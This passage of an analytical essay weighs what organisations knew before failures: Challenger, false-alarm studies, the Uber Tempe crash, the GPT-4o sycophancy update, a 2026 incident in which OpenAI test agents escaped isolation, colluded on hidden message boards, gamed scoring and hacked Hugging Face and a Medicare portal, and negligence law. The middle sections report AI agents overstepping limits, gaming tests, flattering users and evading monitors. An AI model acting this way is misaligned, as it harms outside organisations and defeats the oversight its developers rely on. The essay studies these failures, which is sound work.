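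An investigator has to choose such categories without using the outcome. After Challenger, "memos that mention cold weather" looks like an obvious category, but before the accident it was one of many. Whether a 1% chance of harm justifies a delay is a separate question that depends on how bad the harm would be and on the downsides of waiting.

### How often the dismissed warnings were right

A manager who knows that most warnings come to nothing may start to dismiss them all. Critics of regulation make a similar argument against the precautionary principle, under which regulators act against a possible danger before they have full proof. These critics expect the principle to produce many false alarms.

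In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
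| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced. Their selection of cases does not support so broad a claim. Most of the 88 cases came from a few works by critics of regulation, so they are not a sample of all warnings. The missed warnings they use for comparison came largely from an earlier volume made up entirely of missed warnings. Comparing the two collections cannot show which mistake is more common.

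The share of false alarms also depends on how one counts the unsettled cases. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner considered settled, 4 (12.5%) were false alarms. If the 32 unsettled cases all turned out to be false alarms too, the share would be 36 of 64 (56%). The 11 cases in which no regulator acted most closely resemble ignored warnings, and they include the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, but the scare had already lowered vaccination rates in Britain.

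Some of the 28 "real" risks are also disputed. The review builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox objected that that study had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

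Hansen and Tickner's review does support a narrower conclusion, that when a company dismisses a warning as a false alarm, this is weak evidence that the danger is imaginary. People who compile lists of false alarms can be expected to choose their clearest examples, yet even on these lists, Hansen and Tickner found that many of the dangers were real and few were plainly imaginary.

Hindsight can also be unfair to people who act on a warning. In January 1976, a new flu virus that resembled the deadly 1918 strain infected soldiers at a US Army base, and one died. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

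Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was defensible given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic might have killed. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. This is a better reason to criticise the decision than the fact that the epidemic didn't arrive, because someone could have pointed it out at the time.

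### A fair test

Someone judging whether a harm was knowable can correct for much of hindsight bias by counting only evidence dated before the event, stating how many comparable warnings there were, and asking what a reasonable person with that evidence would have done at the time.

Dated evidence protects against memories that have changed. But accepting only written warnings would reward people who write nothing down, like the GM employees who took no notes at safety meetings. The evidence should therefore include what was available outside the company, such as published test methods, earlier accidents and records that anyone could have checked. Old patient records like those that exposed the weakness in Epic's sepsis model would count, even if nobody at the hospital had written a warning.

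The number of comparable warnings is often hard to establish, because investigators rarely collect the ones that weren't followed by harm. If they can't find the number, they should say so and give less weight to the fact that a warning existed. The number also affects what response was reasonable. A manager who receives three serious warnings a month can look into each one, but one who receives 300 needs a system for sorting them and may be at fault for not having one.

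The reasonable person in the third rule could investigate the warning rather than ignore it or cancel the release. A quick check, such as plotting the shuttle flights against temperature, may be worth doing even if the warning is probably wrong.

An investigator can also use Kamin and Rachlinski's method by giving the file, with everything after the decision removed, to qualified people who don't know what happened. If most of them would have gone ahead, the decision is hard to call unreasonable, unless the whole profession had grown too relaxed. It would be difficult to find such people for a famous disaster, but most hospital incidents aren't widely known.

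In the case of the woman who died after waiting three hours, the tester's email was dated the Friday before and reported six errors in forty cases. Suppose the hospital received 30 warnings about the tool that week, and only three described a fault that could kill. A reasonable director would have had time to read all three and put an extra nurse on the slow queue. If the director read the email and did nothing, it would be a weak defence to say that the danger was obvious only in hindsight.

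Suppose instead that the tester never ran that batch, and that the only warning was the line "may be less accurate for unusual symptoms" in a list of the tool's 200 known limitations. After her death, that line would look like a prediction, but on the Friday nothing would have made it stand out from the other 199. It would therefore be unfair to claim that the director had known. The investigator would still have to ask whether the company should have tested such cases. The answer would probably be yes, because doctors have long known that some heart attacks cause no chest pain.

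## What developers knew before their AI systems failed

The hospital case was invented, with warnings clear enough to serve as an example. Three real AI failures left enough dated evidence to ask the same questions about them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

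### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was running Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

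The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). At 43 mph, the car was then about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The NTSB found that the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

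By any reasonable standard, this hazard was knowable without test data. People cross roads away from crosswalks in every city, and a team reviewing the software on paper, as in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), would soon have asked what the software would do when someone did.

Uber had deliberately disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, as METRO Magazine reported. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Streetsblog USA (2018), the software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car had to brake hard. The car had about 80 feet left at that point, and stopping from 43 mph on a dry road takes roughly 90 feet with the brakes fully on. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Emergency braking would probably not have prevented the collision, but it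 could have made the impact much slower.

Uber's reason made some sense, because a car that brakes hard at every false alarm may be hit from behind. But the choice left the operator as the only safeguard in an emergency, and the software was not designed to alert her. According to the NTSB findings in Bus & Motorcoach News, she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the police believed she was watching a television show.

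| Date | What people at Uber knew | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2018 | The software could not brake hard in an emergency | Relied on the operator |
| February 2018 | Test cars were suffering damage nearly every other day | Kept testing |
| 13 March 2018 | A manager had warned executives about the technology and the operators | Kept testing |
| 18 March 2018 | A test car had killed a pedestrian | Stopped testing on public roads |

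Five days before the fatal crash in Tempe, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving division, other executives and company lawyers (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Miller told them that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He blamed both the technology and the people Uber employed to watch it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Both failed in the crash. Miller left Uber that month, and the public learned of the email only in December, when the news site The Information published it.

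The executives could have learned from Miller's email that neither the cars nor their operators were reliable, though not that Herzberg would cross Mill Avenue that Sunday. Even someone who received many complaints could have singled this one out because it gave the division's own collision rate. Five days was not enough time to rewrite the software, but the executives could have taken the cars off the road.

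Uber said that it regretted the crash and would "further prioritize safety". It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have detected Herzberg and braked in time. The NTSB blamed the division's "inadequate safety culture", among other causes. According to Transport Topics, these included the operator's inattention and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while probably impaired by drugs. Arizona could hardly have stepped in, because its officials had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the state's oversight committee had met only twice.

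How much Uber knew therefore varied between parts of the failure. Whoever approved the braking policy knew that the car could not brake hard by itself, and the executives knew about the collisions if they read Miller's email. Uber could at least have known that the system didn't account for jaywalkers, but that alone doesn't establish that anyone there had noticed.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained how this had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

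Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

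By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and they changed its standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The favourable trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then checked it partly by whether users liked it. Either a better model or a more flattering one would probably have passed that check. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from a different way of judging the model.

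*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can encourage sycophancy. OpenAI could have run a more specific test for this quickly and cheaply, by asking the model the same question with and without a hint of what the user believes and counting how often the answer shifted towards the hint. The sycophancy was therefore a knowable hazard.

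It is harder to say that the people who approved the release knew about the problem, because the warning they received didn't specify what was wrong. The medical director would be in the same position after reading that the triage tool "seems a bit odd with cardiac patients". A reasonable director would ask the tester for examples, which takes an afternoon, before deciding whether to delay the release.

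Almost everything known about this decision comes from OpenAI, which had some reason to describe the warning as vague. But the company also made the unflattering admission that it had heard the warning and overruled it. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measured results looked good.

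### Signs before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The company was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with more safeguards, played a smaller part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

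The earliest reported warning came months before the incident, in emails from two OpenAI employees to top executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes the emails. The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
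|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could come out on time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Tests continued, and the significance of the messages was still unclear to the leaders who handled the July outage |
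| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to suspicious activity by agents in a hacking test | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken control of an internal system | They shut the system down, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody had noticed that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Tests continued |
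| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

The *Times* reporters had seen the messages, so there is little reason to doubt that the employees sent their warning. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's position is that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying the same article in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

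If the employees' account is right, people with power over the schedule knew that the tests lacked proper monitoring, but not necessarily that agents would attack another company. The reported reply also shows that a release date can affect tests of a model that nobody plans to release. The research model had no launch to delay, so the executives were presumably thinking of other models, but all the models depended on the same company's testing and security.

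OpenAI later confirmed an important part of the employees' complaint. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledged that it already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most use of coding agents by its staff, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might have given less warning, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour. The internal team had seen the message board about six weeks before the breach, much earlier than the estimated alert.

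### The decision not to stop

The on-call staff's decision on 27 June looks worse now than it may have looked that day. They were watching a hacking test, which naturally sets off security alarms. If most earlier alarms of this kind had been harmless, the staff had some reason to expect that this one was too. But they had traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and moving through OpenAI's network, which the test did not require. They knew enough to pause the run and ask someone who understood the models' behaviour.

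OpenAI has since changed what happens after such an alert. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Someone now needs a good reason to continue after one of these alerts, whereas in June someone needed a good reason to stop the test, much as Thiokol's engineers had to justify delaying the launch.

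Staff responded faster and more thoroughly on 5 July. They treated the takeover as a security breach, so they removed the exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they did not change the agents, which had learned during training to look for such flaws. By 8 July the agents had found another route to the internet and built a new message board.

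GM's engineers had made a similar mistake when they classified stalling cars as an inconvenience. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and may need several specialist teams to handle it. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but in July the leaders in charge of the response still did not know that it existed or what it meant. This looks like another case of what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

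OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits that the company ought to have responded earlier, not just that it was able to. The evidence supports that admission, because staff had recorded the signals at the time, had connected some of them to the right test, and could have paused that test without losing much.

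People at OpenAI knew of the hazard in the cases of the message board and the forbidden internet access. The on-call staff who decided not to stop the test also knew of it, although they may not have understood how serious it was. If the *Times* is right, the executives knew that monitoring was weak. This evidence does not show that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

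OpenAI's agents entered the systems of at least one other outside organisation besides Hugging Face that summer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

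The breach's significance for the timeline depends on when OpenAI found out about it. If anyone there knew in June, the company had a clear example of an agent entering an outside system weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and had even less excuse for continuing. If OpenAI discovered the breach later, while searching old records, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system, which would also support the two employees' complaint.

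By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The list gives some idea of how often similar behaviour happened without causing a disaster. One strange message board might have been an oddity, but many cases within two months suggest a pattern. Someone could have seen it at the time if one person had been responsible for collecting the cases.

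### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the break-in: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment. They had planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI asked them back twice to look at more data, so they spent six days there in total. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and let them question its researchers.

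Wijk and colleagues disclosed several limits on their investigation. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. They could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis contained mistakes and tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents the model was reading about. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked.

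These limits matter most for establishing who knew what. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. The late-May observation fell outside the agreed dates. The decision of 27 June fell within them, but the investigators had no mandate to judge the company's safeguards or its response. The public therefore has a fairly detailed outside account of what the agents did, but depends on OpenAI and the *Times* to learn what people at the company knew.

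In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI for inviting the researchers but objected that the company chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The objection is fair, and the older cases show why independence matters. The Rogers Commission questioned the managers who had approved Challenger's launch and published contradictions in their testimony. The NTSB could examine Uber's safety culture without Uber's consent. Nobody with comparable powers has yet published an account of why OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

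### What researchers had predicted in public

Ten years before the break-in, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016) described the basic problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei then worked at Google and now runs Anthropic. They called the problem reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. They expected reward hacking to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex. One of their suggestions was a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a cheating system could exploit, with an alarm that stops the system if it does.

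OpenAI already knew about the problem. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI recalled a program it had studied a decade earlier, which played a boat-racing game and kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The company also had evidence specific to the hacking test. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anyone who combined the 2016 prediction with the number of unsolved tasks could have expected many agents to look for ways to cheat.

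"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) made a broad forecast. Reward hacking already existed when Amodei and colleagues wrote about it, so they could safely predict more of it. They did not predict when it would become dangerous, or that hundreds of separate agents would cooperate to attack another company.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

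The prediction fits the July incident well but not perfectly. OpenAI's own staff had started the agents, which then used an authorised test for unauthorised purposes, so the incident began differently from the rogue deployment METR had described. METR also said "plausibly" without giving a probability, so one incident cannot show how accurate its judgement was. The companies had considerable influence over the exercise. They could withdraw without public notice and remove confidential information, and METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered weak and not very relevant. Still, OpenAI had taken part and METR prepared a private report for each participant, so the company could hardly say that nobody had raised the possibility of agents misbehaving on its own computers.

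The predictions were useful to different degrees, depending on how closely they described the harm.

| Prediction | Who could have made it before July | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will cheat on their tests | Amodei and colleagues did so in 2016 | Remove impossible tasks and check how agents reach their answers |
| Agents inside AI companies may soon act without permission | METR did so in May 2026 | Monitor internal tests and make them easy to stop |
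| Agents in OpenAI's tests will communicate and reach the internet | Staff who had already seen it happen | Pause the tests until the agents are properly isolated |
| Agents will break into Hugging Face on 11 July | Nobody | None beyond those above |

Any of the precautions in the first three rows might have stopped or shortened the attack, whichever company the agents had chosen, so nobody had to make the last prediction to prevent the harm. METR had foreseen this kind of failure, though the details surprised Cotra.

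The precaution that OpenAI did take was more fragile. It had tested the isolated environments in which the agents worked, but those environments shared a service connected to the outside, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. OpenAI might compare these flaws to the cracks on the Aloha flight and call the failure an epistemic accident, in Downer's term. That defence is much weaker for what happened after 5 July, because by then OpenAI's staff had seen the isolation fail.

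Within weeks of the attack, both Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Google reported a milder problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), saying that in rare cases its model had tried to game its grading during training.

Several companies with different models and staff have now seen related behaviour, so one company's bad luck or carelessness can't explain all of it. Most of the disclosures came after the July 2026 attack, so they don't prove that OpenAI should have foreseen it, though California argues in its lawsuit against the company that the harm was already foreseeable. A company that runs a similar test in 2027 without monitoring its agents will find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen an attack, because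 there will be several published examples of what can go wrong.

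## How negligence law treats a hazard the company knew or should have known

Most American claims over accidental injury rest on negligence, which is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In these cases, a court has to decide what the company should have foreseen, and that helps determine who pays. The family of the woman who died after the triage tool sent her to the slow queue could sue the software company, the hospital or both.

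### The steps of a negligence claim

The family would have to prove that the software company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her death, and that they suffered harm. Causation has two parts. Factual cause depends on whether she would have lived if the company had been careful. Proximate cause depends on whether her death was connected closely enough to the carelessness that it is fair to make the company pay. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, reviews how American courts handle these steps and finds that foreseeability matters at three of them.

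| Step | Question in the family's case | Who usually decides | Role of foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the company have to take care for the safety of patients like her? | Judge | In most states, some harm of this sort must have been foreseeable |
| Breach | Did it take less care than a reasonable company would have? | Jury | The more likely and serious the foreseeable harm, the more care the company owed |
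| Factual cause | Would she have lived if it had taken that care? | Jury | None |
| Proximate cause | Was her death the kind of harm that made the conduct careless? | Jury | The harm must resemble the foreseeable risk |
| Harm | What did the family lose? | Jury | None |

In the most famous American case on duty, decided in 1928, New York's highest court held that a railway owed no duty to Helen Palsgraf. A guard had accidentally made a parcel of fireworks fall, and the explosion injured her some distance away. The court reasoned that nobody could have foreseen danger to someone in her position. A dissenting judge argued that everyone owes a general duty of care, and that a jury should decide whether an injury was too remote. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states do, and New York's courts examine the facts of each case closely. The difference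 matters because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before any jury hears it.

To decide breach, jurors judge the risk the defendant created, regardless of the injury that followed. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, even though they owe very different sums. Courts tell jurors to consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but the drawbridge experiment suggests that many jurors can't do this.

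The words "should have known" extend negligence to hazards the company could reasonably have discovered. If the software company never tested its product on heart attacks without chest pain, and a reasonable company would have, the family can win without showing that anybody there knew of the fault. Actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages, an extra sum that a jury can award to punish especially bad conduct.

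Proximate cause can cover some odd accidents. In one New York case from the 1930s, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court treated the death as foreseeable, although hardly anyone would have predicted how it happened.

The family could also sue under product liability law. Under its strict form, they would have to prove that the tool was defective but not that the company was careless, and foreseeability plays a smaller part. Courts are still deciding whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. But product liability fits poorly where a company has supplied nothing to anyone. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists a company's internal use of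 its models among the areas that this law has trouble reaching. OpenAI's hacking tests, which led to the Hugging Face break-in, were internal use.

### How broadly to describe the harm

When a court must decide what a company could have known, each side describes the harm in the way that helps its case. The woman's family would describe a heart attack that was rated as less serious than it was, and the company would describe an unusual mix of symptoms that no engineer could have predicted.

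Abungu discusses a very similar case, in which an AI agent that schedules operations gives a critical heart patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. That argument could end the case in a state where judges consider the particular facts when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care.

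Other legal scholars also argue for the broader description. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise, and would apply this test when deciding proximate cause. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing negligence law can handle AI with some adjustment, provided courts ask only whether the category of harm was foreseeable.

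Abungu gives another reason why developers, rather than the people they injure, should pay for unforeseen harm. Abungu argues that developers chose the opacity that makes AI errors hard to foresee, though many scholars treat it as a fact of nature. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem. Developers of large AI models concentrated on accurate results and gave up the ability to explain them, although simpler designs exist whose reasoning people can follow. They also chose to let agents act without asking permission. Abungu concludes that developers should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

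The argument about simpler designs is the weaker part, because for most of what large models do, developers could choose only between an opaque system and none. A decision tree, which is a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, might sort patients tolerably well, but it can't hold a conversation or write software. Developers have much more choice about autonomy, since they can decide what an agent may do before a person checks it and how closely to watch it. OpenAI, for example, could have run its existing monitors on the hacking tests.

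Abungu's proposal is narrower than the argument behind it. When deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, judges would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it was caused by the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent (misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human intentions). Juries would decide breach and proximate cause as they do now. The proposal would change nothing in states such as Oregon, which already presume a duty.

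One objection is that if every injury by an agent is foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement excludes nothing and liability would have no limit. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have made the related point that people can't take precautions against harm they can't foresee, so making them pay for it won't make them more careful. Abungu answers that the law also exists to compensate victims, that the proposal excludes purely financial losses, and that a careful developer could still win before a jury.

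That last answer seems right to me as a matter of legal structure, and the hospital case shows why.

To prove breach, the family would have to name something a reasonable company would have done, such as testing the system on heart attacks without chest pain. The judge would let the case proceed on a hazard described as broadly as "AI may hurt patients," but the family could not win with that description alone. Liability would become unlimited only if courts accepted descriptions that broad at every step.

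The restriction to personal injury leaves a large gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face physically injured nobody. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. The break-in would probably qualify, since hacking into another company is a crime when a person does it. Ramakrishnan would also let a plaintiff reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves this way or clearly performs less safely than people may expect. This would help outsiders who can't see a developer's records.

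American courts have sometimes gone further and shifted the burden of proof to the defendant. In a 1970 California case that Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Partly for that reason, nobody saw how they drowned, so the court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A developer that did not monitor its AI agents could similarly have to prove that this failure had not caused the harm.

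### The Hand formula and Ford's memo

Even after a court accepts that a harm was foreseeable, someone has to decide how much care it called for. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a rule in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

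B < P × L

Juries rarely hear the formula, but judges and scholars use it to explain what reasonable care means. The best-known figures for applying it come from a 1973 Ford memo, which Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces. Ford estimated that a change to prevent fuel leaks would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million. It expected the change to prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. At $200,000 for a death, $67,000 for a burn and $700 for a vehicle, the benefit was $49.5 million. Since the cost of the change (B) was nearly three times the expected harm (P × L), Ford did not have to make the change under the formula.

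The memo became notorious because people connected it with the Ford Pinto, a small car with a fuel tank behind the rear axle. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had learned from crash tests how easily rear-end collisions ruptured the fuel system, but had built the car anyway. The magazine put the burn deaths at 500 or more. In the popular version of the story, Ford had calculated that paying for deaths was cheaper than spending $11 on each Pinto.

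The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that this version was wrong about the memo. Ford wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to oppose a proposed rule. The calculation concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered vehicles from every manufacturer. The $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society. The Pinto had already been on sale for more than two years, so the memo can't have guided its design. *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a law journal article by the psychologist MacCoun, repeated the mistaken version nine years after Schwartz's article.

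The value placed on a life largely decides the result. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) argues that companies have set it too low and recommends $9.1 million, the figure then used for American transport policy, which is about $1.7 million in 1973 prices. The table applies both values to the rollover rule and to a set of rear-end repairs, costing $15.30 a car, for the Pinto and its sister model, the Mercury Bobcat. NHTSA's 1978 recall covered about 1.4 million cars, and its investigators knew of 27 deaths.

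| Precaution | Cost (B) | Expected loss (P × L) at $200,000 a death | Expected loss at $1.7 million a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing leaks in rollovers, all makes | $137 million | $49.5 million | $320 million |
| Rear-end repairs, Pinto and Bobcat | $21 million | $5 million | $46 million |

The formula requires neither precaution at the regulator's figure and both at Viscusi's. The second row is rough because it leaves out burns and later deaths, and the repairs would not have saved everyone. Americans were also poorer in 1973 and might have paid less for safety. But any value above about $800,000 a death would have justified both precautions.

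With AI, the probability of harm may be as uncertain as the value of a life. If a forecast of rare failures is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the expected harm (P × L) could be well below the burden of precaution (B) or well above it.

### What the courts decided about the Pinto

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles an hour. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. Grimshaw's case went to the jury on negligence and strict liability.

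The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes evidence that Ford's decision-makers knew of the hazard. Ford had developed the Pinto in a hurry, and the car's styling dictated where the fuel tank went. Crash tests at 21 miles an hour punctured the tank and made it leak. Engineers passed the results up to the vice presidents who approved production. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testified that management had left out cheap repairs to save money. In April 1971, managers discussed a report on how much Ford could save by delaying such changes. The court relied on the cost analysis in that report, not on the 1973 memo.

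The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award. The evidence supported a finding that Ford had shown "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury, a more serious fault than negligence.

Ford objected that the trial judge had told jurors to consider Ford's disregard of "possible" results. Ford argued that a safer design is almost always possible, so almost any design decision would fail that test. The appeal court agreed that "probability" was the better word, but held that the wording had not affected the verdict because the plaintiffs had argued that injury was virtually certain. AI companies have the same interest in distinguishing possible from probable harm, since nearly any harm from a general-purpose model is possible.

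The court's account favours the winning side, because appeal judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to it. The Pinto was not unusually deadly overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on Schwartz's research, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. However, Ford's tests had shown the danger of rear-end crashes, and a later analysis put the Pinto's rate of fatal fires in those crashes about 22% above that of other small cars.

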